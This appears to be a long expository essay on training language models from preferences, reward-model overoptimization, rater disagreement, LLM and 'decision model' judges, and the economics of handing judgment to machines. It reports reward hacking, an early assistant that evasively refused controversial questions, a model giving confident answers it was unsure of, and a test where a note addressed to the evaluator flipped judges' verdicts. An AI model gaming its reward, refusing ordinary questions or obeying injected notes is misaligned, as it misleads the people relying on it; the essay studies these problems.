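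The researchers started with an assistant trained on human feedback to be helpful, with no training to avoid harm. It answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, then criticized its answers in light of a principle and rewrote them. The researchers trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers. This model then produced pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the procedure was as before.

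Bai and colleagues argued that this makes the aims of training easier to see, because people can read ten principles but can't work out what tens of thousands of human choices reward overall. However, short principles leave a lot to interpretation, and how the labelling model applies them depends on its own training, so the judgment is partly codified and partly learned. The researchers also admitted choosing the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

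Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human feedback. But the comparison was not quite even, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The earlier crowdworkers, whose choices had trained the human-feedback assistants, had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions, which human raters could have followed too.

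### How developers combine the sources

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, developers now usually start by training a model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. They then train it on preferences, judged by a person or, more often, by a small network that predicts human taste. Finally, they use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the training of reasoning models as a change from subjective preferences to verifiable outcomes.

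Preferences still matter where no program can check the answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trained an open model using checkers for tasks such as mathematics. For other tasks, a reward model trained on preference pairs compared each answer with a fixed reference answer. This reward model was itself a language model and could reach the right verdict by bad reasoning, so another model reduced its reward during training when that happened. This improved results by between 0.5% and 3% on every benchmark tested. Both *Step 3.5 Flash* and *Rufus-Air* also penalize long answers. *Rufus-Air* used an existing public reward model instead of collecting new human labels, and so adopted whatever judgments had gone into that model.

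Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues did their work, uses both human and AI feedback. Its Claude models rank possible responses against a constitution, and later models can train on the rankings. The current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), replaced a list of separate principles with a long explanation of Anthropic's reasons, because the company believes a model needs to understand them to handle new situations well. People still make comparisons too, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks.

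### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model is a proxy, so training against it can lead to reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

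The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers used two methods of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold score then followed

d(a − b·d),

and with reinforcement learning it followed d(a − b·log d). The constant a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

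Larger reward models and more comparisons improved results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but, surprisingly, did not over-optimize more. Its quality peaked at about the same distance from the starting point as a smaller model's.

One explanation is that a proxy score consists of true quality plus random error, so the highest-scoring answers rank highly partly because of errors in their favor. If quality and error vary equally, only half of an answer's apparent advantage is real. This explains why the gains are smaller than the scores suggest, but not why quality falls, because half of a growing advantage still grows. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors were distributed differently than this explanation assumes or there was another problem. For example, a reward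 model may be badly wrong about kinds of answers that were rare in its training data.

The penalty for drifting did not solve this problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on quality as stopping training early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

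Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

A small K limits the model's improvement by restricting how far it can drift. When K is large, the shortage of data becomes the limit, and further drifting risks over-optimization. Developers should therefore let K grow in line with log M. Performance improves slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

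They also cite evidence that combining several reward models, or scoring answers pessimistically, reduces the damage. A more hands-on method is to look for the tricks a model has learned. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training an image model on several rewards at once, examining how the best version exploited them, and training a second model with extra rewards that discourage those tricks.

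### Errors that raters share

All these experiments treat one model's verdicts as the truth, so they cannot show what happens when the raters are wrong. Random errors are the less serious problem, because developers can mostly make up for them with more data. In most of the Atari games, human comparisons did about as well as the same number of error-free ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer error-free ones. Human error may explain only part of that loss, since contractors also worked at uneven rates and differed from one another. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language model training is robust to erroneous rewards when a model does the grading.

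Errors are worse when many raters make them in the same direction. A rater who has no time to check an answer may judge it by how confident it sounds or how much it flatters them. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. The reward model will score the wrong answer 0.41 points higher, and more comparisons will only make that estimate more precise. The language model trained on these scores will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

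Raters can share an error, as the earlier crowdworkers did when they preferred evasive answers. The assistant that Bai and colleagues had trained on those choices often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Recent models still show misplaced confidence, and raters' tastes are one of several possible causes. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

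Raters can also follow their instructions correctly and still teach a reward model the wrong priorities. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and the reward model learned from those labels. For the final evaluation, they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

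### When raters disagree

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A > B > C, and the other 40% rank them B > C > A. A developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.24 |

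A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but the reward model ranks B first. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, and the best fit matches each answer's predicted average win rate to its actual one. This is because the slope of the loss with respect to each score is the difference between the predicted and actual wins, and that slope is zero at the minimum. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank the answers by how often they win overall.

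Ranking options by their average wins is an old voting rule called the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks options this way whenever the choices depend on "hidden context", which is information missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood.

There is a case for B, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters put A last. But the result depends on which comparisons the developer collects. A would have won with 60% of the votes if nobody had been asked about C, and it would also come first if most of the comparisons were between A and B.

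The Borda count also ignores how much people care, so when raters disagree, the share who prefer an answer may only show how many people are on each side. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, most of them from well-off families. Suppose that hearing about a grant for low-income students is worth 20 to the 20% who could get it and −1 to everyone else. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 on average, but 80% of users would prefer an answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 points higher.

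If hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, the reward model still ranks the answers by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Raters who understand the rule can also gain by lying. In the example with three answers, the 60% who like A best could falsely rank B last. B's average would then fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%. This matters more if the raters are users with a stake in the outcome than if they are contractors with none.

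Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for these effects in a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the combined model.

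Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that raters disagreed or applied different standards. The answers themselves could explain 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The method could therefore detect that the data mixed different standards without knowing which one each rater had used.

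A developer can then choose answers by the bottom of the range, which rules out those that some raters would strongly object to. In one version, this cut the rate of preferring the harmful answer to a jailbreak to 13.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard combined model. Predicting a range did not help by itself, since the same version preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of jailbreaks when it did not use the bottom of the range. These results are for reward models, and the researchers did not use the models to train a chatbot.

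Other remedies change the voting rule or avoid the vote. Rafailov and colleagues mention the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the example above, this means always giving answer A. This policy follows the majority but still doesn't account for how much people care. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, cites methods that learn a separate reward for each user and others that score several objectives separately. A personal reward would let the college chatbot mention the grant to the students who need it, if the chatbot had enough feedback from each of them. It would be less useful for deciding whether a chatbot should answer dangerous questions, because the answer affects people other than the user.

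## How closely machine judges match human ones

By the 1960s, psychologists were building models to substitute for experts. They found that a formula fitted only to an expert's judgments often predicts outcomes better than the expert does.

### Clinicians and their formulas

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses. For each psychologist, he regressed the ratings on the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. The resulting 11 weights are a model of that psychologist.

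Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between judgments and the diagnosis, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their models 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they were modeled on. The gain is small, but it required no new information about the patients. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

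This result is surprising because the psychologists believed that the questionnaire had to be read as a pattern, which a weighted sum of scores cannot do. Goldberg attributed it to human inconsistency. Because of boredom, fatigue, illness or distractions, a psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days. A regression on hundreds of ratings averages out most of these fluctuations and leaves the weights that the psychologist tends to use, which the model then applies the same way every time.

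Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists had a similar effect. The average rating was more accurate (0.35) than the typical model, and modelling it did not help (0.33) because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But a regression fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46. Much of the remaining gap arises because the psychologists weighted the scales wrongly in similar ways, which neither modelling nor averaging can correct.

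### The lens-model equation

Psychologists describe these results with the lens-model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy r into parts:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the available information predicts the outcome. Rₛ, which psychologists call consistency, measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's judgments. G is the correlation between these two weighted sums, so it is high if the judge weighs the information correctly. C is the correlation between the two sums' prediction errors. It is positive if the judge notices something useful that a weighted sum does not capture.

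A model of the judge applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is G·Rₑ. If the model's accuracy is 0.5, the judge's consistency is 0.8 and C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. When C is zero, any judge with some skill and less than perfect consistency will do worse than the model.

The judge can still outperform the model if C is large enough. If Rₑ is 0.6 in this example, the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the second term is 0.48 × C. The judge performs as well as the model when this term reaches 0.1, which happens when C is about 0.21.

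For the bank, C measures what the reviewer learns on the telephone. The bank could not distinguish this from the reviewer's lapses using the log alone, but if it also knows which payments turned out to be fraudulent, it can check whether the reviewer's departures from the usual cutoff predict fraud. If they do, the bank would lose useful information by replacing the reviewer with a formula.

In most published studies, the loss was smaller than the gain. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) Accuracy averaged 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. Consistency averaged 0.80, and C only 0.05. The models' advantage was larger when outcomes were more predictable, and smaller when judges had more expertise or had to work out the relevant facts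 instead of receiving them as numbers. The models' accuracy is G·Rₑ calculated from each study's own data, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that a real test of a model requires new cases.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviewed only realistic tasks in which judges received no feedback. The model did better than the judge in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, though Kaufmann and Wittmann did not consider this clear evidence that expertise matters. A bank with an experienced reviewer can probably expect the smaller gain.

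### Judgments with no outcome to check

All of these studies compared the judgments with an outcome. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded any study that did not, because the equation requires one. In four of Kaufmann and Wittmann's tasks, the outcome was itself someone's opinion, such as another physician's assessment. The average gain in those tasks was 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, which is too wide to show whether there was a gain or a loss.

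Goldberg proposed his method for situations without outcome data, but acknowledged that he could test it only where such data existed. If judges did not beat their models in those tests, he thought it reasonable to assume that they would not do so where outcome data were missing. This assumption is plausible when an outcome exists but nobody has recorded it. One of his examples was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates the risk that a caller will attempt suicide and rarely learns what happened.

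A pure payoff judgment is different because there may be no outcome to record. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a later article on the same kind of formula, discusses using equal weights to decide which bullet the Denver police should carry. Tests can establish what a bullet does, but not how much an officer's safety should count against a bystander's.

A model of the judge still removes inconsistency in such cases. If the bank's reviewer treats the same payment differently on Monday and Friday for no reason, at least one of the decisions doesn't fit the reviewer's payoffs. But without outcomes nobody can calculate C, so nobody can show whether the reviewer departs from the formula by mistake or because of something the formula misses. The bank could ask the reviewer to reconsider the payments on which the reviewer and the formula disagree. The standard is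 then the reviewer's considered view, which may also be wrong.

### Language-model judges and decision models

The models of the 1960s could judge a case only after somebody had turned it into a few numbers, whereas a language model can judge a case described in ordinary words. Usually, a developer gives it a question, one or two answers and some instructions, and it writes a verdict. These judges have known biases, such as favouring an answer because of its length or because it comes first. To reduce the effect of order, researchers often run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time.

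Decision models give a verdict without generating text. The company TypeSafe introduced the first, Jev, in September 2026, and dozens of others soon followed. These models accept three kinds of question (a choice between named options, a yes-or-no question, or a score on an ordered scale) and return a probability for each option. TypeSafe has not published Jev's design, but *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) showed how to get the same behaviour from an ordinary language model.

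A language model writes by calculating a probability for every word or symbol that could come next. Li and Wagle number the options and end the prompt where the number of the best option would appear. If the model gives "1" a probability of 54% and "2" a probability of 6%, with the rest spread over irrelevant continuations, rescaling the two to add up to 100% gives 90% for the first option and 10% for the second. This method is fast and takes little computation because it requires little more than processing the prompt once.

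With no extra training, a model with 4 billion parameters answered 81.4% of 231 test questions correctly when it gave a quick verdict. It scored the same when it wrote out an answer without reasoning first, and 94.8% when it could reason in writing before choosing.

The probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and the share of its verdicts that were right. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 84 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 58 are right. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.02, so the error is 0.04.

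### Fourteen decision models compared

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares 14 decision models with four judges that write a verdict, using eleven established benchmarks in which a judge evaluates the work of AI systems. The four judges were Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the decision models picked the right answer in 66.6% to 84.6% of pairs. GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it, and Opus scored 94.7%.

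Decision models did much better when they had a reference answer. For each question, GPT-5.6 reasoned and wrote one short answer, and the decision model only had to check whether a response reached the same conclusion. Eleven of the 14 then scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the two judges that reason. This is consistent with the decision models having lacked reasoning, which GPT-5.6 now supplied. A comparison of two small models built on the same base supports this explanation. The ordinary language model scored 84.0% when it could reason, while the decision model scored 68.3% with a checklist and no reference. But the reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, compared with 0.7 seconds for the decision model.

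One reference answer works for any number of responses to the same question. In a test with 16 responses per question, a reference and 16 calls to Jev cost half a cent, compared with 8 cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The two were about equally good at finding a correct response.

The benefit of a reference depends on the kind of question. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, four of the five strongest decision models scored lower with a reference than without one. Jev's score, for example, fell from 81.7% to 75.4%. This may be because agreement with a reference is a poor guide to quality when a question has many good answers, or when the answers differ in more than their conclusions. Payoff judgments often have these features.

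The best decision models were also the best calibrated of all the judges. Jev had a calibration error of 0.019, and three others had errors between 0.024 and 0.031. The four judges that write verdicts had errors between 0.038 and 0.087. Other decision models were worse, with errors as high as 0.132.

Good calibration lets two models divide the work. Subramanian had a decision model judge every item and sent the ones it was least sure about to Opus, using a confidence cutoff fixed in advance on separate data. On LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether a judge can tell which answer followed the instructions, this matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7% with only 17% of the items sent to Opus. On JudgeBench, which was harder, sending Opus 41% of the items gave an accuracy of 91.5%, and sending it 60% gave 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. The saving therefore depends on how many cases need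 to be worked out, which a bank would have to measure on its own payments.

These results come from a single run of each test. They probably understate what decision models can do, because several that rank higher on general leaderboards were too large or too expensive to include.

### The typical choice and the spread of choices

Accuracy makes sense as a measure when there is one right verdict. When people have different payoffs, a machine can match the most common choice and still be a poor stand-in for the population. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested ten decision models and eight language models for this problem. They used three sets of human data:

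- a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which asked households how they would change their spending if their earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%. Each question had seven possible answers, and the models answered as 1,000 real respondents, described by age, income, education and other characteristics.
- five economic games. In one, players choose how many of 100 boxes to open and earn money for each, but lose everything if they open the one that contains a bomb.
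- a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one, such as working from home, at different wages.

The third comes closest to measuring payoffs, since the choices show how much pay people would give up for flexibility.

Saxena and colleagues used a kind of Turing test to measure how well a model captures typical behaviour. They calculated how often a random answer from the model would be more common among people than a random human answer. Suppose 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A model that always chooses A wins whenever the person chose B or C, which is 50% of the time. A random person wins against another random person 31% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2). The model seems more human than a person on this test because it always makes the most common choice.

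They measured the spread separately. For the survey, they used the KL divergence between the human and machine answers, which developers also use to penalize drift in training. For the games and the job choices, where the options have a natural order, they used the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, if A, B and C are one step apart, 30% of the model's answers would have to move one step and 20% two steps, so the distance is 0.7 steps. Both measures are zero when the distributions match perfectly.

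Four decision models, including Jev, that rank highly on general benchmarks matched the spread of human choices better than the language models in all three settings. In the survey, they were closer to people in all 36 comparisons. Most of the language models concentrated their answers so narrowly that they did worse than an even split between the seven options. Neither kind of model was consistently better at capturing the typical answer.

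In the games, the four decision models again matched the spread of human choices better than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons, but every language model matched the typical answer better. Several language models scored higher than people on the Turing test, for the reason in the example. Human choices in some of the games were so varied that it was hard to improve on predicting an even split. Some of the decision models' advantage in the games may therefore come from spreading their answers widely, and not from having learned how people choose.

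The difference between the decision models and the language models is clearest in the job choices. As the flexible job's pay fell relative to the standard job's, the share of people who chose it declined gradually, because some people value flexibility more than others. The decision models reproduced this gradual decline. The language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other at a particular wage, as a single person with fixed payoffs would.

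Neither kind of model reproduced human inattention, and most of the models showed almost none. The economists who ran the experiment had estimated that 25–30% of applicants were not paying attention and chose at random, and Saxena and colleagues removed this effect before making the comparison. The models' attentiveness is useful when they act as judges, but it makes a simulated population less realistic. The human data were public before the models were trained, so the models may have seen some of the results. The survey and the job experiment covered only the United States.

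These tests use a decision model's probabilities in a different way from Subramanian's. If 40% of people get a sum wrong, a well-calibrated judge of correctness should give the right answer a probability near 100%, while a good model of the population should give it 60%. A firm needs to know which kind of probability its decision model provides. A bank needs the first kind to check a calculation and the second to predict whether a refusal would offend its customers.

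### Nine judges and two votes

If one machine judge is unreliable, a firm could ask several and take a vote, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that language models often make the same mistakes. Averaging worked for Goldberg's psychologists because many of their errors were unrelated.

He gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. He then measured the correlation φ between the errors of each pair of judges, which would be 1 if they were wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors were unrelated. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as

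k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas about 0.02% would be expected if they were independent.

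Kohli found much the same when the task was to choose the better of two responses. The nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Errors were nearly as correlated between judges from different developers as between judges from the same developer. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

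People share errors too, but apparently less than the machine judges do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison is rough because he drew the labels from the pooled answers to each item and did not follow individual people. An error here also means only disagreement with the majority of the hundred labellers, who were sometimes almost evenly divided. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

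Most of Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025. A more recent study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found that ten judges with publicly available weights were worth 3.51 votes, which is better than Kohli's result but still far from ten. The study also shows that counting every vote separately can lead to the wrong conclusion. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, this method found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each comparison as one observation.

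A bank using nine models to review a suspicious payment should treat a unanimous verdict as roughly two or three independent opinions. It can calculate the number for its own panel if it has some payments with known outcomes. For a pure payoff judgment, it can only measure how often the models disagree with its staff's decisions on the same cases.

### What agreement with people can establish

A high agreement rate can be almost meaningless. If a bank's reviewer refuses 2% of payments, a machine that approves everything agrees with the reviewer 98% of the time and stops no fraud. The bank needs to know which payments the machine and the reviewer disagree about and what those disagreements cost.

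Agreement with human preferences is also a poor test of whether a judge can recognize a correct answer. On a set of 313 human preferences between chatbot answers, Subramanian's 14 decision models and the two written judges without reasoning agreed with people between 80% and 86% of the time. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify correct answers, the same 16 judges scored between 67% and 85%. Haiku and GPT-5.6 were almost level on human preferences, at 82.6% and 83.1%, but 14 points apart on correctness.

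Where judgments can be checked against outcomes, a machine that agrees less with people can be more accurate. A machine that agreed perfectly with one of Goldberg's psychologists would have had the same accuracy as that psychologist. The psychologists averaged 0.28, while their imperfect copies averaged 0.31. A perfect copy of the judges in the bail study would have repeated their mistakes about who was dangerous. A firm that can check outcomes should use them to test both the machine and the people.

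For payoffs with no outcome, agreement with people may be the only evidence. It can show that a machine would treat similar cases as these people did. That is enough if the firm trusts their judgment and only wants to apply it more widely, but it doesn't show that they weighed the right things. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, similarly distinguishes evaluating something against a criterion from deciding which considerations should matter. He points out that a perfectly consistent evaluator can apply a bad criterion on a large scale, a danger that grows if cheaper evaluation leads firms to use more of it.

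Agreement with people on ordinary cases is also a poor guide to how a judge will handle cases designed to fool it. Subramanian gave the worse of two answers an added note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed at most 4.7% of the correct verdicts from five decision models, but between 16.7% and 49.0% from the other nine. Mercury-Decide, the most easily fooled, was among the five most accurate on ordinary comparisons. A bank that let such a model read the message attached to a payment would give fraudsters a way to influence the verdict.

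## When a firm gains by handing over judgment

A firm can gain by handing judgment to a machine that makes more mistakes than its staff if the machine saves enough time, and it can lose even with an error-free machine if the payoffs cost too much to write down. The 2019 model by Agrawal and colleagues contains most of what is needed to work out whether a firm would gain or lose.

Suppose a bank can offer a business customer a standard loan, which always earns 100, or a larger one, which earns 150 in some situations and nothing in others. In the model's notation, the safe action pays S, and in any given situation the risky one pays R with probability v (here one half) and otherwise r, with R > S > r. Once a forecast has identified the situation, each period of thought reveals the payoff with probability λ, and each period of delay multiplies what the bank eventually earns by δ. Adding up the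 chances of succeeding now, in the next period and so on gives the fraction of the payoff that survives the delay on average:

λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ).

Someone who knows the payoff chooses the larger loan when it earns 150 and the standard one otherwise, which is worth vR + (1 − v)S, or 125 on average. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, λ̂ is 0.909, so a case that a person judges is worth 113.6. The delay lowers the value by 11.4, but the firm still does better than if it offered everyone the standard loan.

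### Which cases go to the machine

Agrawal and colleagues go on to consider N possible situations, ordered from the most common to the least common. Situations 1 to k come up so often that someone has already worked out the best action and programmed it into the machine. The machine can also recognize situations k + 1 to m, but nobody has codified what to do in them, so a person judges each one as it arises. It cannot tell situations m + 1 to N apart, so the bank takes the safe action in all of them. If the three groups have total probabilities P₁, P₂ and P₃, the average payoff is

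(P₁ + λ̂P₂)[vR + (1 − v)S] + P₃S.

With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the bank earns 119.1 per case.

People therefore handle the middle of the range, and the machine takes both the most common cases and the least understood ones. Working out the best action for a common case is worth the effort because the answer can be used many times. In the cases the machine cannot tell apart, thinking isn't worth the time, and a machine can apply the default as well as a person can. Agrawal and colleagues offered this split as speculation. It conflicts with a view they attribute to many economists, that people have the advantage in the most complex tasks. But automating the least understood cases is a modest achievement, because the machine gives everyone the standard loan and earns the same 100 a person would.

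Better prediction raises m. If the bank learns to recognize half of the situations it could not tell apart before, the share of cases that people judge rises from 30% to 35%, and the average payoff rises by 0.7. Codification raises k. If the bank instead writes rules for a third of the cases that people originally judged, their share falls from 30% to 20%, and the payoff rises by 1.1. Although better prediction increases the share of cases that people judge, it can also lead to codification, because once people start judging a new kind of case, the firm can study their decisions and program them.

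The split also affects which work a firm can outsource. A contract can specify what to do in the codified situations and in those that get the default, but not in those that need judgment. In Agrawal and colleagues' derivation, a higher m makes a firm more likely to bring the work in-house, and a higher k makes it less likely, though they state the reverse in their closing remark on the subject. They cite a finding that airlines are more likely to merge with their regional partners where bad weather often causes delays. This fits the derivation if bad weather calls for decisions that firms can't anticipate in a contract.

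### When prediction makes judgment more valuable

Prediction and judgment are complements if improving one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. In the model, which they are depends on how quickly people judge.

Suppose there are only two situations, equally likely. Without a forecast, the loan officer can think about one of them and, if the larger loan would pay there, go on to think about the other. When λ is 0.5, this takes so long that it is worth only 97.1 on average, so the bank offers the standard loan, which is worth 100. A forecast adds 13.6, raising the payoff to 113.6. If the officer gets faster and λ rises to 0.56, the forecast adds 15.8, so up to this point better judgment makes the forecast more valuable.

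A still faster officer finds it worthwhile to think about both situations even without a forecast. At λ = 1, the bank earns 112.5 without a forecast and 125 with one, so the forecast adds only 12.5. Prediction and judgment are now substitutes, because part of the forecast's value was that it saved the officer from thinking about situations that don't arise.

There is also a lower limit, here a λ of 0.29, below which thinking isn't worth the delay and a forecast has no value. Agrawal and colleagues' summary, that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult, describes the lower limit but omits the upper one.

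### A break-even for replacing a person

The following extension of Agrawal and colleagues' model uses the invented figures for the two loans to calculate when a firm should replace a person's judgment with a machine's. Agrawal and colleagues did not make this calculation themselves.

Suppose the bank can write down the payoff of the larger loan in every situation for a one-off cost of 10,000. The machine then acts at once and always picks the better loan, so each case is worth 125 instead of 113.6. The bank gains 11.4 per case and recovers its 10,000 after 880 cases. In general, a one-off cost of F is recovered after

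F / [(1 − λ̂)(vR + (1 − v)S)]

cases.

A learned judge may be cheaper to set up, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it costs nothing and picks the wrong loan with probability ε, whichever loan is right. Choosing the standard loan when the larger one would have earned 150 loses 50. Choosing the larger loan when it earns nothing loses 100. The two mistakes are equally common here, so the average mistake loses 75 and a case is worth 125 − 75ε. The learned judge beats the person if 75ε is less than 11.4, which means ε is below about 15%.

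Both break-even points depend heavily on how quickly the person works.

| Person's chance of success per period | Payoff per case without the machine | Cases needed to recover 10,000 | Error rate below which a free learned judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100.0 | 400 | 33% |
| 50% | 113.6 | 880 | 15% |
| 80% | 122.0 | 3,280 | 4% |

In the first row, judgment is so slow that the bank would give everyone the standard loan. The machine then only has to do better than that policy, which it can do even if it is wrong in nearly a third of cases.

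These figures assume that the forecast is always right, payoffs stay the same, and the bank knows ε and bears all the losses. They also assume that the person is unpaid and always gets the right answer in the end. Paying the person 5 per case would raise the limit on ε from 15% to 22%. If the person was unpaid but wrong 10% of the time, the limit would rise to 24%. People can be wrong more often than that. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), a model judge was right 75.6% of the time about whether one agent had completed its task, and people were right 67.9% of the time. Combining the two gave 82.1%, although the researchers had no significance tests for these differences.

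The type of mistake a machine makes matters as much as the number of mistakes. A machine that errs only by failing to offer the larger loan when it was better could do so in 45% of those situations and still beat the person. If it errs only by offering the larger loan when that loan earns nothing, it can do so in at most 23% of those situations and still beat the person. A bank that knows only its machine's overall accuracy cannot tell which of these limits applies.

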